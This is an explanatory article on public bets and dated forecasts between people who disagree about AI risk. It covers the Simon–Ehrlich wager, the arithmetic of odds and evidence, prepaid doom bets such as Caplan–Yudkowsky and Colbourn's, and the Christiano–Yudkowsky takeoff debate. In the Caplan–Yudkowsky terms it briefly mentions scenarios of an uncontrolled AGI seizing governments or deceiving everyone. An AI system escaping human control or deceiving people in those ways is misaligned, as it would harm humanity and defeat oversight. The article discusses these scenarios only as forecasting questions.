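# Public bets and registered predictions between AI risk optimists and pessimists

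## What the two sides disagree about and how odds express it

Since 2017, people who disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, or how fast it will advance, have made public bets against each other and published dated forecasts that readers can check later. The participants include economists, AI researchers, forecasters and critics of the technology. A bet needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding who has won. A registered prediction serves the same purpose without money. It is a dated public forecast, ideally with a probability and resolution criteria.

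AI risk pessimists assign a high probability to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, while AI risk optimists assign it a very low one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) gives the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99 per cent and that of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner for work on neural networks, as effectively zero.

The habit of answering an argument with an offer to bet came to this debate largely from economists. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that academics earn rewards "mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right", and proposed markets in which scientists would bet money on disputed questions. The economist Alex Tabarrok supplied the slogan in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). People who overclaim lose more by betting than people who mean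 what they say, so a willingness to bet is some sign of honest belief. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he added that two people who want to bet must first agree on terms, which forces them to turn a general attitude into a specific claim. The terms then stay on record, so neither party can quietly revise them. Tabarrok also holds that even small bets change what people say, though he cites no study for this there.

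### Pace and danger

The words "optimist" and "pessimist" cover two separate disputes. The first is about how soon AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning ability about equal to people's across most intellectual tasks, and how quickly it will then become far stronger (takeoff speed). The second is about danger, specifically whether very capable AI would stay under human control. A person who expects AGI in a hundred years can consider the present risk tiny without having any opinion about control. Another may expect AGI in three years and feel calm because they trust engineers to fix faults as they appear. A bet on what AI can do by a given date tests the first dispute but hardly tests the second.

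In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to find where optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions and premises, then compared the two sides' arguments to identify the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were resolved. On average, 40.1 per cent of the roots concerned cause and effect, 25.7 per cent concerned forecasts and only 11.1 per cent concerned values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of expert opinion, and language models did the sorting, with human checks on part of it. Still, the result is encouraging for would-be bettors, because a wager can't settle a clash of values.

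Their comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy shows both disputes. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which leaves time for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves. This disagreement is partly about pace, which dated forecasts can address. They also disagree about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, which no capability milestone would resolve.

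Field's survey of 111 AI experts found a similar division over control, with one cluster of respondents regarding AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The survey asked about timing and danger separately. It found that 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43 per cent that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. But 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so a good many respondents must have thought the risks both overstated and worth attention. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, so the comparisons between professions are weak.

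The labels can fit badly, as they do for Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who disagree about the pace of AI progress but are not far apart on policy. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, doubts that AGI is near; the headline of a February 2025 column on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page states that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". He told the Taipei Times (2023) that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", but that he did worry about systems "we don't have very good control over". *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, by Marcus and Brundage, explains in a note to their bet that Brundage, a former adviser on AGI readiness at OpenAI, expects very rapid progress and wants "brakes" on it. By April 2026 Brundage was running an institute that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies, which he discussed with Alan Rozenshtein in *Scaling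 Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

Three other people recur in this history. Bryan Caplan is an economist with a long record of public bets. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he calls the fear of AI ending the world "fanciful". Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in that bet, is a founder of the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and is among its most pessimistic writers. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, takes the danger seriously but expects AI's effects to build up over years, while Yudkowsky expects something more abrupt.

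### What odds reveal about belief

Suppose Ann stakes $30 that an event will happen by the end of next year, and Ben stakes $10 that it will not. If Ann's probability for the event is *p*, she expects to gain 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) dollars, or 40*p* − 30. This is zero when *p* is 0.75, the break-even probability of her bet. In general, a bettor's break-even probability of winning is their own stake divided by the total staked, which for Ann is 30/40. Ann expects to make money if she thinks the event is more than 75 per cent likely, and Ben expects to make money if he thinks it is less than 75 per cent likely.

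Someone who knows only that the bet exists can therefore infer only a bound on each person's probability. Ann presumably thinks the event is at least 75 per cent likely, but her figure could be 76 or 99 per cent. Ben's might be anything from zero to 75 per cent. Hanson made this point using the example of the meteorologist Alfred Wegener, whose contemporaries dismissed his theory of continental drift. If Wegener had offered to stake one unit against four, he would have been claiming "at least" a 20 per cent chance of vindication. A forecaster whose probability is exactly at break-even should accept either side of the bet. Tabarrok made this argument about the election forecaster Nate Silver in 2012 and suggested choosing Silver's side by coin toss.

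Even the bound that odds place on a bettor's beliefs depends on the bettor's motives. Tabarrok concedes that the economist Noah Smith once made bets with two people, arranged so that he could not lose. Each opponent thought him a fool, and neither bet revealed what he believed. The economist Tyler Cowen, writing on the same blog, compares small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team, in which pride matters more than the money. Marcus and Brundage warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds of their own bet.

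How much the outcome should change a bystander's view is a separate calculation based on the likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability under one view divided by its probability under the other. The number of bits of evidence is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so a ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit. Each pair of beliefs below would lead Ann and Ben to accept the same bet of $30 against $10.

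| Ann's probability | Ben's probability | Evidence if the event happens | Evidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 74% | 1.03 to 1 for Ann (0.04 bits) | 1.08 to 1 for Ben (0.12 bits) |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 for Ann (0.58 bits) | 4 to 1 for Ben (2 bits) |
| 99% | 10% | 9.9 to 1 for Ann (3.3 bits) | 90 to 1 for Ben (6.5 bits) |

In the middle row, a bystander who began with equal trust in Ann and Ben should move to 60 per cent for Ann if she wins and 20 per cent if she loses. In the top row, the bystander should barely move whoever wins. The stakes are the same in every row, so a published probability is more useful to readers than published odds.

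A bet on catastrophe provides little evidence about which side was right if the catastrophe never happens, even when the two forecasts are far apart. In an exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent. Yet if the century ends safely, the sceptics will have given that outcome 99.88 per cent and the concerned group 80 per cent, a ratio of only 1.25 to 1. That is about a third of a bit of evidence after a wait of several decades. Bettors who want to learn something sooner have to find nearer events to which the two sides assign clearly different probabilities, and those events are useful only to the extent that they are connected to the catastrophe itself.

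### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Much of this betting is modeled on a wager about metals between Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, and Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*. A blogger at Econlib (2013) names Simon first among his influences in "putting your money where your mouth is", ahead of Hanson and Caplan. Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials scarcer and more expensive. Simon argued that they grow cheaper in the long run because people respond to scarcity by using less, searching for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. He challenged Ehrlich to a bet, letting him choose any materials and any period longer than a year.

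Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, the parties signed a contract on 6 October 1980 for a notional $1,000 of the metals, with a clause that voided the bet if the United States was at war when it fell due. After ten years the loser would pay the change in the basket's inflation-adjusted price. Ehrlich's cheque, dated 11 October 1990, was for $576.07. The real price had fallen by 36 per cent, which came to that amount because the original $1,000 was equivalent to nearly $1,600 in 1990 money.

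Unlike in Ann and Ben's bet, the payment grew with the price change. Each side therefore had reason to care about the size of the movement as well as its direction, and the contract doesn't imply a simple bound on the probability either man gave to a rise. *Better lucky than good* (2022), a study in *Ecological Economics*, treats the wager as a short sale by Simon of Ehrlich's metals. Ehrlich's side could lose no more than the inflation-adjusted value of the basket, whereas Simon's possible loss was unlimited.

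Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) notes that writers have often cited Simon's victory to portray environmentalists as misguided doomsayers. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, tested whether the result supports that portrayal. They simulated buying equal dollar amounts of the same five metals at the start of each of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008, and tracked the inflation-adjusted price. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of these bets. The decade from 1980 to 1990 was among his 15 worst, and the one from 1998 to 2008 would have been his best.

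HumanProgress, a site sympathetic to Simon's outlook, reran the exercise with data extended to 2019 and prices measured in hours of blue-collar work instead of inflation-adjusted dollars. On that measure Simon wins 54.2 per cent of the time. His share rises to 69.9 per cent once the war clause removes 37 of the 110 periods. Both analyses use overlapping decades. A bet that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951, so a century of prices holds only about ten separate trials. The percentages are too imprecise to decide a winner, but they do show that the result depended heavily on the starting year, and that a reasonable change in how to measure the price could reverse the long-run verdict.

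Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that metal prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to one another, so a fall in prices doesn't show whether the total is running down. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet on 15 trends they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide levels, temperature and the gap between rich and poor. Simon refused, arguing that the trends were too remote from human welfare. He would have lost on 11 of them. Each side wanted to bet on the indicators that mattered in its own theory, and the first bet happened to use Simon's.

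A few months after Ehrlich paid up, the pessimist won a different environmental bet. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows records that the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from Hugh Ellsaesser, a sceptic about global warming, when 1990 was the hottest year on record by all three measures. Ellsaesser was unmoved and said, "I think he lucked out." The complaint is self-serving, but Ehrlich could also have blamed luck for his loss, and the price history gives that explanation some support.

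Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* notes that Simon always admitted he could lose, and this limits how much his win can prove. Suppose his theory made a fall in real prices over a decade 70 per cent likely and Ehrlich's made it 30 per cent likely (both figures are invented). Simon's win would then favour his theory by 2.3 to 1, or 1.2 bits. An observer who started at even odds should afterwards give Simon's theory a 70 per cent chance and Ehrlich's 30 per cent. Both insight and luck contributed to the result, and a single decade of prices is not enough to tell how much each mattered.

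Caplan accepts this about single bets. In Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, he calls most of them "only marginally" informative and compares one win to winning one tennis match. He argues that a long record, such as his own 14 wins out of 14, is the telling evidence. He is right, but judging a record also requires knowing the odds of each bet. Someone guessing by coin toss would win 14 even-chance bets in a row once in 16,384 attempts, whereas anyone who bet on 14 events that were each 95 per cent likely would win every bet about half the time.

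## Prepaid bets on AI ending the world

A pessimist cannot profit from an ordinary bet on human extinction, whatever odds the optimist offers. If the pessimist is right, nobody will be left to pay or collect, and if the pessimist is wrong, they owe the optimist money. Bostrom (2002) wrote in *Existential Risks* that only a fool would take the pessimist's side, since there would be "no chance of getting paid whether one won or lost".

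Prepayment solves this problem by having the optimist pay the pessimist as soon as they agree on terms. If the world ends, the pessimist has already had use of the money, and if the deadline passes safely, the pessimist repays a larger sum. *Betting on bad futures* illustrates this with Alice and Bob. Alice thinks the world will end in a year, so she takes Bob's money today and enjoys it until then. If she is wrong, she returns it with interest plus a penalty.

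On Econlib in 2012, the economist Garett Jones called such a contract an "uninsurance policy". The pessimist collects a premium at the start, as an insurer does, but pays out only if no disaster comes. One of Jones's examples was a person convinced that US government bonds would be worthless in twelve years. He suggested that this person might take $1 today and promise to pay $2 in twelve years if they could put up collateral, or perhaps $4 if they could not.

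Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in August 2007. In *The Apocalypse Bet*, he imagined one person who expects the world to end in 2020 and another who expects it to end in 2030. The second pays the first X dollars a year until 2020 and then receives 2X dollars a year until 2030. He hoped that a market in such contracts would show when people expected an apocalypse. Hanson objected that the market's prices would only reproduce interest rates, which already combine people's preference for having money sooner with their beliefs about whether anyone will have to repay. Yudkowsky later added a note to his post saying that Hanson had shown why the idea would not work. In 2017 he used prepayment anyway, in a bet with Caplan.

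### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for US consumer prices, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 GMT. Yudkowsky wrote the detailed terms, which Caplan published in full.

Under the bet's central clause, the world has not ended if "there are still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky wins only if those humans are gone and an AGI outside human control is diverting most of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment", the resources of space that people might otherwise have used, to events of little humane value. Caplan would therefore win even if a disaster killed several billion people, or if an AI seized every government but kept some people alive.

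If the result is ambiguous, the two sides must agree on a third party to decide it. The third party must give most weight to what is happening to the cosmic endowment, which Yudkowsky said is what he actually cares about. But Caplan wins if any human who is not a computer upload survives, so the third party would decide only odd cases, such as a world where people exist only as software.

Another clause separates misuse from loss of control. Caplan wins if a particular person controlled the AGI, wanted to end the world in a specific way and succeeded. He does not win if somebody built an AGI and "turned it loose" because they thought it was a great idea, which Yudkowsky said would not surprise him. The distinction matters to the theory of AI risk but has no financial value to Caplan, who noted that he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause because he could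 not collect if it happened.

Yudkowsky also specified that the world counts as intact if people still seem to be walking about and nothing like AGI has definitely happened, even if someone argues that reality is a simulation or that a hidden AGI is deceiving everyone. Caplan's heirs may collect if he dies, and Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt if Yudkowsky dies, provided that heir inherits more than $200 from him. If the consumer price index disappears or becomes unreliable, the two men will agree on another measure or ask a third party, with the aim of giving Caplan back twice what he paid.

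The last condition was that Caplan say in his announcement that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world not to be destroyed and is trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to that end. In a comment under the announcement, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the Go-playing program AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan, meanwhile, had won every bet he made. Yudkowsky wanted to use his losing streak and Caplan's winning streak by betting on something he badly wanted to be wrong about.

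He warned readers that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", so they should not take it as his considered forecast. He did allow them to infer something from his choice of 2030. When he imagined, half in jest, what favour to ask of Caplan's luck, his gut feeling was that survival to 2030 was the most he could reasonably request. That suggests real worry about the 2020s, but it gives no probability.

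### Greg Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has since taken the pessimist's side in at least three similar agreements. The largest was with Vasco Grilo, a donor in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find where money does the most good. Colbourn had said AGI was zero to five years away and doom was about 90 per cent likely once it arrived. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million per year over the next decade in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024).

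Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US consumer price inflation from April 2024 to December 2027. Grilo will choose the recipient in December 2027. If he dies before then, the money goes to the last organisation he named, which was The Humane League, an animal welfare group, when he wrote. He prefers the money to go straight to a charity because he would lose a tenth of it in tax if he received it.

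The payments suited both men's plans. Grilo had given 78 per cent of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think that animal welfare was a better use of money and wanted the bet to increase his donations to it. Colbourn wanted money for PauseAI while he thought it could still make a difference.

In March 2025 Colbourn made a variant of this bet with a forum user called bruce, who gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) says each instalment is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time. Unlike the bets with Caplan and Grilo, this one therefore covers catastrophes well short of extinction. The July 2026 date has passed, but neither side seems to have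 reported publicly whether Colbourn paid.

Caplan then made a bet with Colbourn on Yudkowsky's terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. He describes Colbourn as the first person since Yudkowsky to try to make this bet with him, though Colbourn had complained in 2024 that he had failed to interest Caplan in one.

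| Bet | Paid at once | To be repaid, plus inflation | Counts as survival | Optimist's real return if repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 after 1 January 2030 | Biological humans on Earth's surface | 5.5% a year |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | Colbourn or any heir alive | 21% a year |
| bruce–Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026, $4,375 in January 2028 | More than a billion people | 21% a year |
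| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 after 1 January 2030 | Biological humans on Earth's surface | About 20% a year |

### The break-even arithmetic

Let A be the sum the optimist pays now and B the sum the pessimist repays after T years. Let r be the yearly interest rate after inflation, and p the pessimist's probability that the world ends before the deadline. A repayment of B in T years is worth B/(1 + r)^T today, and the pessimist expects to make it with probability 1 − p. The pessimist therefore gains if

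(1 − p) · B/(1 + r)^T < A,

which is the same as

p > 1 − (A/B) · (1 + r)^T.

For bets where B is twice A, the break-even probability is 50 per cent when r is zero. It falls as r rises, and faster for longer bets. The table uses 13 years for the 2017 bet and 3.75 years for the 2026 bet, the latter an assumption in line with Caplan's "less than 4 years".

| Real interest rate | Break-even p, 2017 bet | Break-even p, 2026 bet |
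|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | About 0% | 39% |
| 10% | Pessimist gains at any p | 29% |

The rule for ordinary bets, a bettor's stake divided by the total staked, gives the same answers once the stakes include interest. At 2 per cent a year, Caplan's $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030, so that is his stake. Yudkowsky's stake is the other $71 of the $200, and 71/200 is 35 per cent. At 5.5 per cent, Caplan's money would double on its own by 2030, so Yudkowsky would be staking nothing and the bet would be an ordinary loan.

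When he announced the bet, Caplan wrote that in his mind it was "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. Below the post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends either. He answered that the difference was that two prominent people were going on record.

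The odds of the 2017 bet are therefore weak evidence of what either man believed. With interest at 2 per cent, even someone who gave AI a 30 per cent chance of ending the world by 2030 should have been willing to take Caplan's side. Caplan has said that he thinks the danger is fanciful, but his willingness to accept these odds does not show it.

If the two sides face different interest rates, they can also both profit without disagreeing about anything, as Hanson objected in 2007. Suppose Caplan could earn 2 per cent after inflation on safe savings, while Yudkowsky would otherwise borrow at 8 per cent. A $100 loan at 8 per cent would cost Yudkowsky $272 by 2030, so paying Caplan $200 is cheaper for him and still gives Caplan a good return. Both should take the bet even if both are certain that the world will survive.

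The 2026 bet looks less like a low-interest loan than the original did. Doubling money in under four years takes a return of roughly 20 per cent a year, and few safe investments come near that. Caplan called it a much better deal than the original for someone who, like him, scoffs at AI-driven extinction. He added that pessimists should see the new terms as better for their side, because AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected. But the shorter term also leaves less time for extinction to happen. An even chance of doom over 13 years corresponds to a constant risk of about 5 per cent a year, and an even chance over three and three-quarter years to about 17 per cent a year. Leaving interest aside, a pessimist's estimate of the yearly risk would need to have more than tripled for the new terms to be as attractive as the old ones.

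### Whether the pessimist will repay

Jones thought the real barrier to selling uninsurance was the seller's trustworthiness. He priced an unsecured promise of $4 the same as a secured promise of $2, which suggests he gave the unsecured promise an even chance of being paid. Caplan took no collateral but accepted roughly the price Jones had suggested for a secured promise.

The formula can also include default risk. If d is the chance that a surviving pessimist fails to pay, and p is now the optimist's own probability of doom, the optimist gains when (1 − p)(1 − d) · B/(1 + r)^T is greater than A. In a similar calculation, Grilo assumed that his money could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year after inflation, the long-run return on global stocks. Over the 3.67 years of the bet, it would grow by a factor of 1.20, whereas full repayment would double it. He therefore needed to receive 60 per cent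 of the promised sum on average to match the return on stocks. Since he considered extinction almost impossible, nearly all of the 40 per cent margin covered the risk that Colbourn would not pay.

Grilo expected to receive 90 per cent, based on what he knew of Colbourn, and estimated that the bet would add $8,720 to his donations. That estimate subtracts the €10,000 he gave up but not the growth he had just allowed for. If he had invested the money, he would have had about €12,000 by 2028, so his expected gain is nearer €6,000, or about $6,600 at his exchange rate.

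How reliably a pessimist will repay depends partly on how pessimistic they are. Readers of *Betting on bad futures* pointed out that Alice, if she is sincere, will have spent everything by the date she expects the world to end, and that Bob, knowing this, will refuse to lend to her. Others replied that Alice could still work to repay him, or could pledge her house and go on living in it. In a comment on Caplan's announcement, a reader called Sam argued that Yudkowsky's credit risk was tied to his belief in the AI danger, so Caplan would keep revising his opinion of that credit risk as the danger became clearer.

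One participant in the discussion of Grilo's bet, who did not expect doom and was considering similar bets, was wary because he doubted that a pessimist could rationally accept one in good faith. He argued that someone almost certain of doom would have selfish reasons to spend the money, and altruistic ones if spending it might help prevent doom. They could deal with the damage to their reputation later in the unlikely event of survival. Colbourn rejected this reasoning, saying that taking short-term gains at everyone else's expense was the attitude that had created the danger, and that he valued his public reputation more than the sums at stake. Grilo had also wondered whether Colbourn might keep the money in 2028 to spend on reducing AI risk, but decided that he would pay because the world would probably look about as risky then as it did in 2024.

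Colbourn, who had offered to bet as much as $250,000, looked for ways to guarantee payment and found a problem with each. He had heard that a contract pledging his house would probably not be enforceable. An escrow agent would tie up the funds and would have to be trustworthy. A contract secured by cryptocurrency would need far more collateral than the debt, in case prices crashed. He thought paying through charities made trust easier. Grilo agreed that it helped, since he was used to donating several thousand dollars a year and the bet felt to him much like another large donation. The agreement with bruce was written as a promised gift, using a legal template that others could copy. But bruce described it as the most accessible option he had and did not claim that a court would certainly enforce it.

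### Whether the pessimist gains anything

Some critics think prepayment gives the pessimist nothing of value, even if both sides trust each other completely. A pessimist who means to honour the 2017 bet must have $200 ready in 2030. If they set that sum aside at the start, they lock up $200 to get the use of $100. If they don't, they can spend a little more before a catastrophe but may go bankrupt if none comes. A participant in the discussion under Grilo's post told Colbourn that he would do better to donate his own money to PauseAI than to lock up twice as much to attract someone else's donation. Another credited Yudkowsky himself with the point that a pessimist who locks up the repayment makes no obvious financial gain.

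The objection holds for anyone who has to set aside the full repayment, but most people repay debts out of later income. Someone with a salary can spend the $100, or keep it for emergencies, and find $200 near the deadline if the world still exists. For sums this small relative to income, paying $200 later hurts roughly twice as much as receiving $100 now helps, so the break-even probability is again 50 per cent before interest. The parties could also set the repayment date a year after the deadline, so that the pessimist could spend all their savings by the deadline and rebuild them afterwards.

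A more serious difficulty is that a bank loan may be cheaper than the bet. Like the bet, a loan doesn't get repaid after extinction. If the pessimist borrows A at a rate i, the expected cost is (1 − p) · A(1 + i)^T, against (1 − p) · B for the bet. Both costs contain the factor 1 − p, so the same option is cheaper whether the borrower thinks doom is impossible or 90 per cent likely. Zach Stein-Perlman applied this to Colbourn, who could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later instead of €20,000 plus inflation.

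Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10 per cent and might rise above 15. Even at 15 per cent, he would have owed only about €16,700 on a €10,000 loan by the end of the bet, although he would have risked losing his collateral in a market crash. Grilo had a better answer to the general argument. If cheaper loans are available, a pessimist should take those first, keep borrowing until the next loan would cost as much as the bet, and then both borrow and bet. On this view, cheaper loans may explain why a pessimist hasn't bet yet, but they don't make the bet worthless once the pessimist has used them up.

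Colbourn also had reasons for the bet that treating it as a loan leaves out. He thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028, because early money might help prevent the catastrophe. He also expected his risky investments to more than double in any future where people survived. He said his main motive was to show how serious he was, and that he would count the bet a success if it led even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he did.

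Colbourn's own forecast gave him little reason to expect a profit. He put the chance of not having to repay at about 50 per cent, and Grilo understood his median date for extinction to be slightly after January 2028. If he received €10,000 and had exactly a 50 per cent chance of repaying €20,000, his expected gain without interest would be zero. Discounting the repayment at 5 per cent a year raises it to about €1,600. One commenter disliked people presenting a bet as a statement of belief when they expect to lose money and count on publicity to make up for it, because onlookers can no longer tell what the bettor thinks. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose, and he had at least stated his probabilities openly.

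### What survival would show

Anyone who checks the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet in 2030 will find that Caplan has won, because no one would be alive to check if Yudkowsky had won. The same is true of every bet on extinction, so the optimists would have a perfect record whether the yearly risk had been one in a million or one in five. Caplan's two bets also share a deadline and a condition, so a single outcome would give him two wins.

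A pessimist who makes such a bet therefore takes a lopsided risk with their reputation. If people survive, they will remember that a prominent pessimist lost, much as they remember Ehrlich as a prophet of scarcity who lost. If the pessimist is right, no one will be around to give them credit. Any benefit to their reputation has to come before the deadline, from the attention the bet attracts. This may be a fair trade for someone who thinks the next few years are the ones that matter.

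Survival is still more probable on the optimist's view, so it is evidence for that view, but its strength depends on when the pessimist expected the disaster. If a pessimist gave even odds to doom before 2030 and an optimist gave it almost no chance, survival favours the optimist by 2 to 1, or one bit. If the pessimist instead put 10 per cent on doom before 2030 and another 80 per cent on doom between 2030 and 2050, survival to 2030 favours the optimist by only 1.1 to 1, or 0.15 bits. This pessimist's probability of doom by 2050 should then fall from 90 per cent to 89.

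Sumner made this point jokingly under Caplan's announcement, writing that he thought Caplan was right because he himself did not expect the world to end "until sometime in the early 2040s". Someone who really held that view could take Caplan's side, win, and remain as pessimistic as before. Yudkowsky never published a probability for 2030 as part of the bet, so nobody can calculate how much a loss should count against his view. Colbourn's bet with Grilo is a better test because Colbourn gave a probability of about 50 per cent for the end of 2027. If the bet ends with everyone alive, his forecast will have done worse than Grilo's by about one bit.

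A much smaller bet addresses the dispute about danger more directly. A reader calling himself entirelyuseless commented under Caplan's post that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, the bet is worth taking for Yudkowsky if he thinks that outcome is less than 1 per cent likely. He can't lose merely because AI progress was slow, as he could if the bet were on the world surviving to a given date. But the bet may never be settled. If superintelligence does not arrive, Yudkowsky keeps the $10 and nobody learns whether it would have been dangerous. If it arrives and people survive, the two men will have to agree that it was unaligned, and Yudkowsky could reasonably argue that their survival suggests it wasn't.

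### Betting on policy instead

Under a 2026 proposal, pessimists would bet that governments will adopt protective policies, rather than betting on extinction. These policies could include a moratorium on building data centres in the United States, a federal AI safety law or a serious agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. Pessimists think people are more likely to survive, or at least to live longer, if such a policy passes. They would therefore win money in futures where they can use it, and lose it mostly in futures where it would have been useless anyway. Nobody would have to pay in advance or trust an opponent for a decade.

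As an example with invented numbers, suppose that everyone gives a moratorium a 20 per cent chance. A pessimist expects to survive with 80 per cent probability if it passes and 30 per cent if it fails, and cares about money only if they survive. A ticket costs c dollars and pays $1 if the moratorium passes. The pessimist has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance of surviving to gain 1 − c dollars and a 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 chance of surviving to lose c dollars, so they break even when c is 40 cents. An optimist who expects to survive either way values the same ticket at 20 cents. If the optimist sells the pessimist a ticket for 30 cents, both are better off by their own estimates, even though they agree about the chance of a moratorium.

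In a bet on whether a policy will pass, the other bettor doesn't need a view on AI risk, so the pessimist can bet with anyone who follows politics. If the policy passes, people will be around to see that the pessimist won, which can't happen in a bet on extinction.

Critics of the proposal doubted that a pessimist could tell which side to take. If the pessimist wants money for reducing the risk, a donation may matter little after an excellent policy has passed, or if no policy comes close to passing and doom is nearly certain. It would matter most somewhere in between, perhaps when a good law has narrowly failed. Betting on a moratorium also gives whoever takes the other side a financial reason to help block it, and it ties up money the pessimist could have spent campaigning for it.

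The ticket's price would also be hard to interpret. A price of 30 cents could mean that traders thought a moratorium 30 per cent likely, or that frightened people were overpaying for a 20 per cent chance. The result would be even weaker evidence about AI, because a legislature can ban something harmless or permit something lethal. The design lets winners collect by having them bet on whether a moratorium will be enacted, but optimists and pessimists may not disagree about that.

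## The attempt by Christiano and Yudkowsky to bet on takeoff speed

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an event they disagreed about that would come early enough for the winner to collect. Between September and November 2021 they argued about takeoff speed in a chat channel, with several other AI researchers joining in, and afterwards published the transcripts. They discussed more than a dozen possible bets but didn't settle the terms of any. Both men feared an AI catastrophe. Christiano thought the danger had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed, so even a clear win for him would not have shown that AI was safe.

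### What each man expected

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had said he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the 3 or 4 per cent he gave as the current rate, so the acceleration would be obvious.

Christiano's main argument was that any AI able to do something dramatic comes after a slightly worse AI able to do nearly the same thing. If one system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and that one would have transformed the world first. He also expected enormous investment. Once a field is worth a lot of money, many teams search for improvements, and a small group seldom finds one that puts it far ahead of the rest. In his rough picture, AI's output doubles every year while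 people do the research. When AI takes over the research, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three months.

Yudkowsky mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thought general intelligence depends on several parts that achieve little until enough of them are in place. He pointed out that chimpanzees share almost all of the human brain's design, yet they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also drew a comparison with nuclear piles, in which a chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 successors on average and grows explosively if each produces 1.001.

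Yudkowsky also doubted that governments and large institutions would let weaker AI change the economy much. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then needed years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that halved the design time would add almost nothing to world output.

A bet on world growth would have expressed the disagreement directly. Yudkowsky agreed that 10 per cent growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano saw the problem: "you don't get to win until doom". Caplan had solved it by paying in advance, but Christiano and Yudkowsky mainly wanted credit for being right, which can't be given in advance, so they needed to bet on an earlier event.

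### The candidate bets

They began with coding assistants. OpenAI had recently released Codex, a model that writes code. Christiano guessed that its value would climb quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He said he might bet on "literally anything else but that" against Christiano's forecast.

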